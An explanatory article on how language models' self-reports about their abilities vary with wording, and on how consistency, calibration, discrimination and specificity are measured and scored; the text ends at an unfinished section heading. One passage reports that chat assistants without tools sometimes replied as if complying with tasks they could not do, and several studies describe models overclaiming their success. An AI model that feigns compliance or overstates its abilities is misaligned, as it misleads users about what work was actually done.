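# Why language models give unstable accounts of their own abilities, and how to make those accounts consistent

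## What it means for a language model to know its own abilities

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people often ask them whether they can read a certain file, search the web, solve a physics problem or say who wrote an obscure book. The answers are self-reports, a term for any statement a model produces about its own abilities, knowledge, behaviour or internal states. Users rely partly on these answers to decide what to delegate and what to double-check, so it matters whether the answers are true and whether they stay the same when the question is repeated.

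Language models often contradict themselves about what they know and can do. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked a model which type of coal is brown and fibrous, and it correctly answered lignite. When they put "Do you know the answer?" before the same question, the model said it did not know. Models can also contradict themselves about tasks they proposed. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had models write a technical problem just inside the limit of their ability and confirm, in a separate prompt, that it was feasible. The researchers then replaced the technical terms with equivalent ones, translated the instructions and shifted the numbers by about 15 percent. The same model could then say that the altered problem was infeasible.

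Neither model changed between the two questions. Understanding how each could still give two different accounts of itself requires a rough picture of how a language model produces an answer.

### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. This computation is a forward pass. The text enters as lists of numbers, one list per token, and goes through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates the lists with the help of the lists at earlier positions. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The last layer yields a score $z_i$ for each candidate token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

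$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. At $T=1$ the model's probabilities are unchanged, and when $T$ is close to zero the top-scoring token is chosen nearly every time. The program then samples a token (draws one at random according to these probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the next pass.

The context window is the text a model can take in at once: the operator's instructions, the conversation, any documents, and the model's own output so far. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a model typically has no explicit way to tell which tokens in the window it wrote and which came from someone else.

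The weights, billions of numbers that fix what each layer does, stay put during a conversation. Training sets them beforehand. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good replies by an assistant. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and the weights shift to make high-scoring responses more likely. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, write the goal as maximising

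$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response drawn from the model with weights $\theta$, and $R$ the reward. The reward can stand for human preferences, a check against a reference answer, or something else entirely, and the choice matters a great deal for what a model ends up saying about itself. Post-training is the collective name for everything after pretraining.

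This procedure has no separate step for looking up what the model can do. "Can you translate Basque?" goes through the same layers as "What is the capital of Peru?". Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 55 percent and "No" 45 percent. Ten answers sampled at $T=1$ will almost certainly be mixed. If we always take the more likely token, the answer is "Yes" every time, until some rewording moves six percentage points to "No" and the answer flips. Park and colleagues warn that small fluctuations near this boundary can change the recorded answer, so they score the underlying probabilities as well as the words. The words alone do not show whether a flipped answer came from a large change inside the model or a tiny one.

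### What a self-report can be about

Self-knowledge is the degree to which a model's self-reports match the facts about that model. Much of the literature uses the term "metacognition", which in psychology means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found no consensus on what the term means for a language model. Specifying what each self-report is about removes much of the confusion, because very different facts make different reports true or false.

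Some reports concern whether a question has an answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses examples such as "Are we alone in the universe" and a word problem that asks how long some earnings will last a person who spends either 3 or 5 dollars a week, without saying which. The right response for every model and every person is to express uncertainty. Recognizing this requires no information about oneself, only a sense of which questions people have been able to settle.

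Other reports concern whether this particular model will succeed at a task. Researchers score these self-reports against the model's measured success rate, which is called behavioural ground truth. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and took the fraction that were correct, so 20 right answers out of 30 meant a true value of two thirds. This rate can be an odd measure of knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four, but it would be strange to say that it three-quarters knows the answer.

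A more serious problem is that a model's success rate can itself change with the wording of the question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares the questions a model gets right under at least one paraphrase with those it gets right under all of them, and finds a wide gap. In some cases, a model could answer an additional 30 percent of the questions when they were rephrased. So when a model's self-report changes with the phrasing, the report may still be accurate, because the ability may have changed too. A fair test has to measure both under the same wording.

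A third group of reports concerns how the model tends to behave, such as whether it gives in to pushback, refuses too much, or pads its answers. Researchers have to collect and rate many responses to check these reports, because no single task is enough. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared the models' answers to a 300-item questionnaire about such habits with human ratings of their actual responses. The average correlation was 0.09, close to zero. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40.

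A model can do well on one of these objects and badly on another. In the experiments of Yin and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly answered only 42.64 percent of the answerable questions. A model that sorted every question correctly into answerable and unanswerable would have earned full marks for self-knowledge on their test. If it was no better than GPT-4 at trivia, it would still have answered more than half of the answerable questions wrong.

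Whether a claim about a model's abilities is true also depends on what "this model" includes. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves et al., 2025) distinguishes the model from the assistant, which is the deployed system with its interface, settings and tools. When OpenAI added a Python interpreter to GPT-4 in 2023, at first as an option for paying subscribers, "I can run this code" was true for some users of the same model and false for others. In the chat logs studied in the paper, the assistant had no tools. When users assumed it had an ability it lacked, it refused outright in only a minority of cases, and in some of the others it replied as if it were complying.

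### Four properties that people run together

Suppose that a self-report has a clear object and that researchers have measured the relevant fact. "Reliable" can still mean at least four things.

A model's self-reports are consistent if they agree despite changes that should not affect the answer, such as paraphrasing the question, translating it or asking it a second time. Testing for consistency doesn't require knowing what the model can actually do.

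Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its success rate. If a model is well calibrated, 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates the tasks it will get right from those it will get wrong. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly picked success has higher confidence than a randomly picked failure, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

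Specificity is the degree to which a self-report fits this model better than it fits other models.

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on every question, however the question is phrased, and gets 60 out of 100 right. It is perfectly consistent, but its calibration error is 0.30, the difference between 90% and 60%. Its AUROC is 0.5, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The table compares it with two other models that are equally accurate and consistent. The last column gives the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which reflects both calibration and discrimination. Lower is better, and giving 50% every time scores 0.25.

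| What the model says | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "90%" to everything | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| "60%" to everything | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| "95%" when it will be right, "85%" when it will be wrong | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.29 |

The model that always gives "60%" is consistent and perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The model in the bottom row is the worst calibrated of the three, yet its user could find all 40 errors by looking for the lower number. Which model is better depends on the use. Someone deciding whether to rely on the system at all wants calibration, but someone deciding which outputs to send to a human reviewer doesn't need it.

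Calibration does not guarantee consistency either, as Kale and Dhami stress. Suppose a model will answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Under one wording, it gives 60% confidence for every question. Under another, it gives 100% for the 60 it will get right and 0% for the rest. It is perfectly calibrated both times, but every report has changed by 40 or 60 percentage points.

Yes-or-no reports allow the same confusions. Park and colleagues note that if a model with 90 percent accuracy answers "Yes" whenever it is asked whether it knows an answer, its reports will match its performance 90 percent of the time, even though they contain no information about the individual question. They think something close to this happened with Gemini 3 Flash, which said yes to 96 percent of the questions. Of the three proprietary models they tested, it had the best raw match and the weakest discrimination.

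Specificity is the easiest of the four to forget, since none of the figures in the table measure it. If a second model gets 90 of the same 100 questions right, the first model's "90%" describes the second model exactly and itself poorly. Even good scores on everything else don't establish specificity. If all models fail the same 40 questions, a model can reach an AUROC of 1 by recognising hard questions, without using any information about itself. Kadavath and colleagues noted in a footnote that a model trained to predict its own success might be learning how hard a question is in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort, 2026) added to this concern by finding that what models say about capable AI agents in general predicts the models' own behaviour about as well as what they say about themselves.

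### Where the question came from

Much later work builds on a study by Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who tested models of up to 52 billion parameters (weights) in two ways. For P(True), a model answered a question, then received the question again with its answer attached and had to choose between "True" and "False". The score was the probability it put on "True". For P(IK), short for "I know", the model had to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. Larger models did better at both. A P(IK) predictor trained on trivia questions reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.606 on story completion.

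Kadavath and colleagues got P(IK) from a "value head", an extra output attached to the network and trained together with the model to give the probability as a number, rather than from anything the model said. They also tried asking in plain language, "With what confidence could you answer this question?", with replies from 0% to 100%, but saw no major gains in early experiments and went on with the value head. The paper is therefore good evidence that a network can learn to predict its own successes, at least on familiar kinds of question, but much weaker evidence about what an assistant will say when a user asks about its abilities.

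Yin and colleagues looked at what models write. To build a dataset called SelfAware, they collected questions from sites such as Quora, kept the 1,032 that three analysts all judged unanswerable, and added 2,337 similar questions with known answers. A program then compared each response with a set of sentences expressing uncertainty. On the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, GPT-4 reached 75.47 percent and two human volunteers averaged 84.93. The gap deserves little weight because the human score rests on 100 questions and half an hour of work, and GPT-4's also rests on a sample of 100. Later work on training still uses the dataset.

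Both of these projects checked models against an external standard. In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) instead had models set their own limits by writing tasks they could or could not do and then attempting them. Even the best model was consistent only 80 percent of the time. In their follow-up, *Mirage of Mastery*, they called for techniques that give models a "balanced, consistent stance" on their own knowledge, which they hoped would improve both explainability and trustworthiness.

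A model's account of its abilities can be consistent and balanced but still inaccurate. A model that outputs "90%" for every task is consistent. *Line of Duty* defines a model as balanced when it overclaims at the same rate as it underclaims, so a model that overclaims on three tasks in ten and underclaims on another three is balanced.

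## Measuring whether the account stays the same

To test consistency, researchers ask a model more than once whether it can do a given task, change only details that should not affect the answer, and count how often the answer changes. The model's yes or no is called a feasibility judgement. Changes can be hard to interpret because they may result from the wording, from random sampling, or from a new version of the task that is harder.

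### How to run the test

The tester first collects tasks, and their difficulty largely determines how stable the model's account appears. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked models to sort rules into those that a fixed check, such as a few lines of code, could settle and those that need someone's judgement. He then reworded the rules with fixed templates. Claude Opus changed its label on 5 percent of the control items and 33 percent of the borderline ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 7 and 44 percent. These labels are not self-reports, but a model's judgements about whether it can do a task probably behave the same way. If so, tasks near the limit of a model's ability will produce many more changed answers than a sample of ordinary user requests.

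Next, the tester puts each task to the model in a fresh conversation, so that the model cannot see its earlier answer, and asks for a fixed reply such as FEASIBLE or INFEASIBLE. The tester then rewords either the question about the task or the task itself, in a way that should not change the answer. The meaning of a flip in the answer depends on which one the tester rewords.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested models that grade text by rewording only the question. For example, they asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" about the same statement. When the question is about feasibility, rewording it doesn't change whether the model can do the task, so the right answer stays the same. Rewording the task itself is riskier because, as the previous section explained, the model's ability can change with the wording.

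Either way, the tester has to check that the two versions are equivalent. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, a model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers threw out any that shared 80 percent or more of their words with the original. A second prompt then checked that both versions asked for the same information, and a separate classifier checked that each implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and judged 92 to 98 percent of them equivalent. Mistakes are easy to make. In an early version of JudgeSense, later withdrawn, one template reversed the meaning of the answers and so inflated the disagreement of every model tested.

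The tester then asks again with the changed prompt and calculates the flip rate, which is the share of tasks on which the two answers differ. Part of that rate may be noise, so the tester also has to repeat the unchanged prompt. Psychologists make the same distinction for questionnaires. Test-retest reliability is agreement between two sittings of the same test, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between two versions meant to measure the same thing.

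Some algebra shows what the repeat is for. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to a task with probability $p$ under wording A and $q$ under wording B, and each answer is an independent draw. Two runs of A disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, two runs of B with probability $2q(1-q)$, and a run of A disagrees with a run of B with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates from the last one leaves

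$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2$$

If rewording a question moves the probability of "Yes" from 55 to 45 percent, answers to the two wordings differ 50.5 percent of the time. Answers to repeats of the original wording already differ 49.5 percent of the time, so the rewording adds only one percentage point of disagreement. If rewording moves the probability from 100 percent to 0, it accounts for all of the disagreement.

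Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the sampling noise, but then a drop from 55 to 45 percent in the probability of answering "yes" rather than "no" looks like a complete reversal.

Bellibatlu and colleagues give each item to the same model four times, twice under each of two wordings, and take the difference between the model's agreement with itself on the same wording and its agreement across wordings. When they reworded an instruction to rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, Llama 3 8B changed its rating on 33 percent of items and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 38 percent. With the wording unchanged, Llama always repeated its rating, but DeepSeek did so only 67 percent of the time. Wording therefore explains all of Llama's changes but only about 5 of DeepSeek's 38 percentage points. A very noisy model can look insensitive to wording on this measure, because its self-agreement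 is already so low that rewording can't reduce agreement much further. For this reason, they don't interpret any result where self-agreement is below 90 percent.

To say what caused the flips, testers also need to compare each edit with an equally large one that should be harmless. Flips are evidence about a particular edit only if they happen more often after it than after the harmless one. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9 percent of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, the answer changed in 14.1 percent. The difference is within statistical error, so the flips after the gender edit are not, on their own, evidence of gender bias.

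### Writing a task and then judging it

The best-known studies of feasibility judgements predate most of these controls. They build on an idea that Tan, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested on simpler material in *Can I understand what I create?* The researchers asked a model to write a paragraph of a set length, such as exactly 56 words, and then asked it in a separate run to count the words. GPT-4's count matched the number requested in 3 percent of cases. The researchers took the mismatch as a failure of self-knowledge, but a model that wrote 63 words and then correctly counted 63 would also fail.

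In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur applied the idea to the limits of a model's abilities. They had each of five models write 450 tasks it should find feasible and 450 it should find infeasible, removed malformed ones by hand, and gave 400 of each kind back to the model that wrote them. The model could either answer or declare the task infeasible and choose from 11 reasons, which the researchers grouped into five categories. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest agreement across the five models.

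| Category | Reasons for infeasibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Functional ceiling | Too little expertise, too much computation, illogical task | 0.59–0.88 |
| Contextual awareness | Missing or incoherent context | 0.57–0.76 |
| Identification of ambiguity | Vague task, no scientific consensus | 0.69–0.90 |
| Ethical integrity | Malicious intent, offensive topic | 0.71–0.92 |
| Temporal perception | Unclear point in time, events after the training data ends | 0.63–0.87 |

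GPT-4o reached the best overall agreement, 80 percent, with a prompt that challenged the model and had it analyse the task first. Mistral Large matched it with a plain prompt. The best models therefore showed about 20 percent disagreement. In the abstract, Kale and Nadadur write that such models are "not sure of their own capabilities more than 80% of the time", which is easy to misread as 80 percent disagreement. Half of the tasks were written to be feasible, so a model that called everything feasible would have scored 50 percent.

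Even 20 percent overstates the yes-or-no disagreement, because the measure also requires the reasons to match. If a model writes a task to be infeasible because of "missing context" and later rejects it as "vague", Kale and Nadadur count that as a disagreement. Their other two scores let readers calculate how often this happened. Foresight is the share of tasks written to be infeasible that the model later rejected for the same reason. Insight is the number of those same-reason rejections divided by the number of all rejections.

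For GPT-4o with the longer prompt, foresight was 0.81, so about 324 of the 400 supposedly infeasible tasks matched completely. The overall score of 0.80 means that 640 of all 800 tasks matched, so 316 of the matches were feasible tasks, and the model later rejected the other 84 feasible tasks. Insight was 0.68, which implies about 476 rejections. Subtracting the 324 and the 84 leaves about 68 tasks that the model called infeasible both times but for different reasons. Only about 8 tasks went from infeasible to feasible. The yes-or-no answer therefore changed on about 92 of the 800 tasks, which means GPT-4o agreed with itself about 89 percent of the time. The same calculation for Mistral Large also gives 89 percent.

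In the reconstructed numbers, more than nine in ten of GPT-4o's yes-or-no flips were on tasks that it had written as feasible and then refused. Kale and Nadadur summarise the direction of such flips with a "confidence balance", the difference between the overclaiming and underclaiming rates divided by the larger of the two. Because this is a ratio, it does not reflect how common the errors are. Rates of 2 and 1 percent give the same score, 0.5, as rates of 40 and 20 percent.

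Some mismatches in reasons hardly show that a model is confused about itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a task about temperatures in New York "exactly 100 years ago from now" as an example of an unclear point in time, but "missing context" seems just as reasonable a label. Many tasks also have little to do with a particular model's abilities. One of Claude's tasks asks how many dreams it takes to build a house out of tomorrow's memories, which nobody can answer. Refusing a malicious request is a matter of policy.

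As with the miscounted paragraph, a model in this study that tries to write an impossible task may accidentally write a possible one, and its later "feasible" is then correct. *Line of Duty* is good evidence that the tasks these models wrote on request often failed to match their later judgements, but weaker evidence that the models' views of their own abilities changed, since the researchers did not ask the same feasibility question twice.

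### Altering tasks the model has accepted

*Mirage of Mastery* comes closer to asking the same question twice. Kale and Nadadur tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in science, technology, engineering and medicine. Each model wrote 34 tasks per domain and confirmed that they were feasible. The researchers then made three altered versions of every task, using the substitutions, translations and shifted numbers described in the previous section. This produced 102 altered tasks per domain for each model, or 408 across the four domains.

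They define two scores. Write $F=1$ when the model judges a task feasible and $F=0$ when it does not, and let $P_j(\tau_i)$ be the $j$-th altered version of task $\tau_i$. With $m$ original tasks and $n$ versions of each,

$$\text{MIRAGE}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[F(P_j(\tau_i))=0\big]$$

This is the share of altered tasks that the model rejects. SKEW puts the original back with its altered versions to form a set $S_i$ of $n+1$ tasks, and takes the share of pairs within the set that received different judgements:

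$$\text{SKEW}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{\binom{n+1}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\mathbb{1}\big[F(\tau_a)\neq F(\tau_b)\big]$$

Here $\tau_a$ and $\tau_b$ run over the tasks in $S_i$. A set with three altered versions has four tasks and six pairs. If the model accepts the original and rejects $k$ of the three versions, it judges $4-k$ tasks feasible and $k$ infeasible, so its judgments differ within $k(4-k)$ of the pairs. MIRAGE for the set is $k/3$ and SKEW is $k(4-k)/6$.

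| Versions rejected | MIRAGE | SKEW |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that rejects every altered version gets the same SKEW as one that rejects a single version in each set. SKEW is therefore a poor guide to how often a model reverses itself. The published scores, with MIRAGE first and SKEW second, are:

| Model | Total | Science | Technology | Engineering | Medicine |
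|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.79 / 0.51 | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.82 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 0.50 | 0.84 / 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.79 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.53 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.79 / 0.46 |
| Mistral Large | 0.58 / 0.35 | 0.96 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.46 / 0.32 | 0.73 / 0.42 | 0.31 / 0.48 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.42 / 0.36 |

By this measure, GPT-4o rejected almost four in five altered versions of tasks it had said it could do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most stable of the four models, rejected almost half.

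Two of the 16 pairs of MIRAGE and SKEW scores in the table are impossible. When $k$ is 1, 2 or 3, the factor $4-k$ lies between 1 and 3, so SKEW must lie between half of MIRAGE and one and a half times MIRAGE. Mistral's MIRAGE of 0.96 in science requires a SKEW of at least 0.48, but the table has 0.34. Claude's MIRAGE of 0.31 in technology allows a SKEW of at most about 0.47, but the table has 0.48.

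The two pairs might be possible if the models judged the original tasks again alongside the altered ones and sometimes rejected them. A set in which the model rejects all four tasks has a SKEW of zero, which would lower Mistral's score. But for the score to fall from 0.48 to 0.34, Mistral would have to reject more than a quarter of its own science tasks in their unaltered form, and substituted terms or shifted numbers could not explain those reversals.

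A second judgement of the originals doesn't explain the totals, though. Each domain has the same number of tasks, so a total should be the mean of the four domain scores. All the MIRAGE totals match this. The SKEW totals for GPT-4o and Mistral should be about 0.50 and 0.42, but the table has 0.51 and 0.35. Claude's SKEW total of 0.32 is lower than any of its four domain scores, so it can't be an average of them. The paper does not explain these discrepancies, so it seems best to rely only on MIRAGE.

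Kale's 2026 conference version adds that specialists checked the altered tasks and removed those that had become harder because of vocabulary or inconsistent data. But it reports the same number of tasks and exactly the same scores as the earlier preprint. If the specialists removed tasks after the preprint, at least some scores should have changed.

### Whether memorization explains the flips

Kale and Nadadur conclude from the MIRAGE scores that a model accepts the original task because it has memorized similar problems and their solutions, mistakes this recall for an ability to reason, and loses confidence when the problem no longer looks familiar. This could be true, but the experiment cannot distinguish their explanation from several simpler ones.

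The models judged the originals and the altered versions under different prompts. The prompt used to confirm the originals opens with "You are given a simple task" and asks for a single word. The prompt for the altered versions tells the model that it has a strong understanding of its boundaries and asks for a brief solution whenever it answers FEASIBLE. Having to produce a solution could easily make a model more cautious. If the second prompt led a model to reject 60 percent of hard tasks, altered or not, its MIRAGE score would be 0.60 even if the alterations had no effect. Testing the original tasks with the second prompt would have settled this, but the study reports no such comparison.

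The alterations may also have changed how hard the tasks were. Raising every number by 15 percent turns a normal body temperature of 37°C into 42.6°C, which is usually fatal, and turns a list of probabilities that add up to 1 into one that adds up to 1.15. "Infeasible" can be a sensible answer to a task altered in this way. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, replaced the technical terms, and its instructions allowed it to add data and rewrite the formulas. In the preprint, Kale and Nadadur report spot checks on 10 percent of the samples. Every task went through substitution, translation and number changes in sequence, so it is impossible to tell from the scores which of the three caused the rejections.

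The choice of tasks also raises the scores. The prompt asked for tasks on "just the right side of your feasibility boundary", and Rhodes found several times more flips on borderline items. GPT-4o's MIRAGE of 0.79 is therefore not an estimate of how often it would reverse itself on ordinary requests.

*Mirage of Mastery* recorded only the models' judgments of whether tasks were feasible, so it did not measure memorization directly. Kale and Nadadur did not look for the tasks in any training data or score whether the models solved them. They took their principle from work on logic puzzles, in which memorization shows up as high accuracy on familiar problems and a sharp drop on slight variants. That test, described in *How to Measure Memorization in Reasoning Tasks*, recomputes the solution of every altered puzzle so that researchers can check the answers.

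The pattern across subjects gives mixed support for memorization. Kale and Nadadur think it supports that explanation because science and medicine are full of standard jargon and textbook problems. Science has the highest MIRAGE for three of the four models, but medicine is the highest for none of them and the lowest for Mistral. A better test would alter familiar problems and new ones of equal difficulty in the same way, then check whether judgements about the familiar ones change more. The study shows that these models often rejected altered versions of tasks they had accepted, and memorization is one of several possible reasons.

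### What disagreement implies about error

Inconsistent answers do reveal something about accuracy. Suppose two prompts ask whether a model can do the same task, and the correct answer is the same for both. Whenever the model says yes to one and no to the other, exactly one of the answers is wrong. If this happens on a share $d$ of tasks, the error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$ under the two prompts must satisfy

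$$e_A+e_B\geq d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{e_A+e_B}{2}\geq\frac{d}{2}$$

If a model is asked twice whether it can do each task and changes its answer on 20 percent of them, it is wrong at least 10 percent of the time on average, because one answer in each conflicting pair must be wrong. This minimum can be calculated without running any of the tasks. The true error rate can be much higher, since the model may also be wrong on tasks where its two answers agree. So a training method that rewards agreement, as KnowRL does, won't necessarily improve accuracy.

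In *Line of Duty*, GPT-4o's yes-or-no disagreement of about 11 percent implies an average error of at least 5 or 6 percent, if we count the label each task received when GPT-4o wrote it as a judgement. In *Mirage of Mastery*, its MIRAGE score of 0.79 would imply an average error of at least 39 percent, but only if the altered tasks were exactly as feasible as the originals, which is uncertain. These lower bounds also don't show which answers were wrong. GPT-4o may have been right to reject the altered tasks and wrong to accept the originals.

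### When the answer is a number

Many systems ask a model for a confidence level instead of a yes or no, and act when it passes a threshold. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these numbers stay the same when the prompt is reworded. The researchers kept a model's answers to trivia questions fixed and asked for its confidence in each answer with three prompts: the original, a paraphrase, and one that asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from one. The questions and answers did not change, so the correct confidence could not have changed.

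The new prompts changed the confidence scores by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. If a system had accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, these changes would have reversed 4.0 to 9.1 percent of its decisions. DeepSeek Flash was more sensitive to the paraphrase, and Claude Sonnet 5 to the reversed question. As with yes-or-no answers, inconsistency implies a minimum error, since two confidence levels that differ by 0.084 must differ from the true probability by at least 0.042 on average.

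Meyer and colleagues had only 99 usable questions per model, so the range from 4.0 to 9.1 percent comes from four to nine flips. Nine flips are compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 16 percent, and four with about 2 to 10 percent. The researchers also did not repeat the unchanged prompt, so some flips could be random variation between runs. This matters less for DeepSeek, which they ran at temperature zero, than for Sonnet, which they ran at its provider's default setting. The flip rate also depends on the threshold, because only scores near 0.8 can easily cross it. Still, the design avoids the main problem of *Mirage of Mastery*, because rewording the confidence question cannot change whether a trivia answer is correct.

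Newer models may be more stable than those in the two 2025 studies. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure payment and a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens of game money. They estimated the sure payment at which each model was indifferent, repeating every choice 50 times and varying the wording and layout. Across OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, variation between repeats and between wordings and layouts mostly shrank. The estimate barely changed for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, but for Claude Opus 5 it shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the model saw the possible payments together or one at a time.

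This stability may not carry over to self-reports. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute it to newer models working out the expected value of the gamble, which is 10 tokens regardless of phrasing. A model has no such formula for working out whether it can do a task. There is also some evidence that models answer questions about themselves less consistently than other questions. *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026) reports that models varied more between repeats when the prompt was self-referential than when it posed an unresolvable philosophical question or one with a checkable answer. The self-referential prompts asked about subjective experience, though, and a question about ability differs because someone can check the answer by giving the model the task.

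## Checking the account against what the model can do

A consistent account can still be wrong, so testers also compare what a model says with what it does. They ask the model for its probability of succeeding at a task, then have it attempt the task and record the result. They ask beforehand because a user deciding whether to delegate a job needs a forecast in advance. After the attempt, the model could inspect its own solution before estimating. Reasoning models complicate this because they work privately before they reply, so they can solve a short task when asked only for a forecast.

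### How to score the forecasts

Let $\hat p_i$ be the forecast for task $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. The simplest measure is overconfidence, the average forecast minus the success rate. Its weakness is that errors in opposite directions cancel. The expected calibration error avoids this. For $N$ tasks in groups $B_k$, each with mean forecast $\bar p_k$ and success rate $\bar y_k$, it is

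$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\big|\bar p_k-\bar y_k\big|$$

The Brier score needs no groups:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

For AUROC, the tester pairs each of the $N_1$ successes with each of the $N_0$ failures. If the success has the higher forecast in $W$ pairs and the two forecasts tie in $T$ pairs,

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{W+\tfrac{1}{2}T}{N_1N_0}$$

Suppose a model forecasts ten tasks and succeeds at five of them:

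| Forecast | Tasks | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.30 too high |
| 60% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 0.27 too high |
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.30 too low |

The average forecast is 0.67 and the success rate is 0.50, so the model is overconfident by 0.17. Its calibration error is larger, 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.29, because the forecasts that were too low, in the bottom row, no longer offset those that were too high. In the Brier score, each success forecast at 90 percent adds a penalty of 0.01, and each failure forecast at 90 percent adds 0.81. The penalties for all ten tasks total 3.21, for an average of 0.321, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 percent. Pairing each of the five successes with each of the five failures gives 25 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 10 pairs, the same forecast in 9 and the lower one in 6. Counting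 ties as half, the AUROC is 14.5/25 = 0.58, a little better than chance.

Suppose every success earns a dollar and every failure costs one. If the model takes all the tasks it rates above 50 percent, it takes eight, gets four right and breaks even. If it uses the same forecasts but takes only the tasks it rates at 90 percent, it earns a dollar.

Ten tasks are far too few for a real test. Only two had a forecast of 20 percent, so the success rate in that row could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have shown a gap of at least 0.2 there.

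The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of success is $q$ and the model states $p$, its expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. A model can't lower its expected penalty by exaggerating or by hedging, which is why some training methods build a reward on this score.

### Forecasts on short coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) ran this kind of test on models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, using 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. In one prompt, the model read a problem and replied only with its estimated chance of solving it, as a percentage. It wrote the code in a separate prompt. The researchers set the reasoning budget of reasoning models to zero so that these models could not work out the solution first.

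Every model overestimated its success rate, even with a warning in the forecasting prompt that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". Like the model in the ten-task example, most could still predict better than chance which tasks they would solve.

More capable models were not reliably better at predicting their own success. The researchers ranked the models within each family by their average score on four benchmarks and found no trend in overconfidence or AUROC for Llama or GPT. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up in ability and AUROC seemed to rise. The Claude models were partly catching up, though, since most had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. Some of the fall in overconfidence could also come from the higher success rate alone, because a model that predicts 80 percent for every task becomes less overconfident just by solving more of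 them. The rise in AUROC is better evidence of improving self-knowledge, because a higher success rate doesn't raise AUROC by itself.

### When failure costs money

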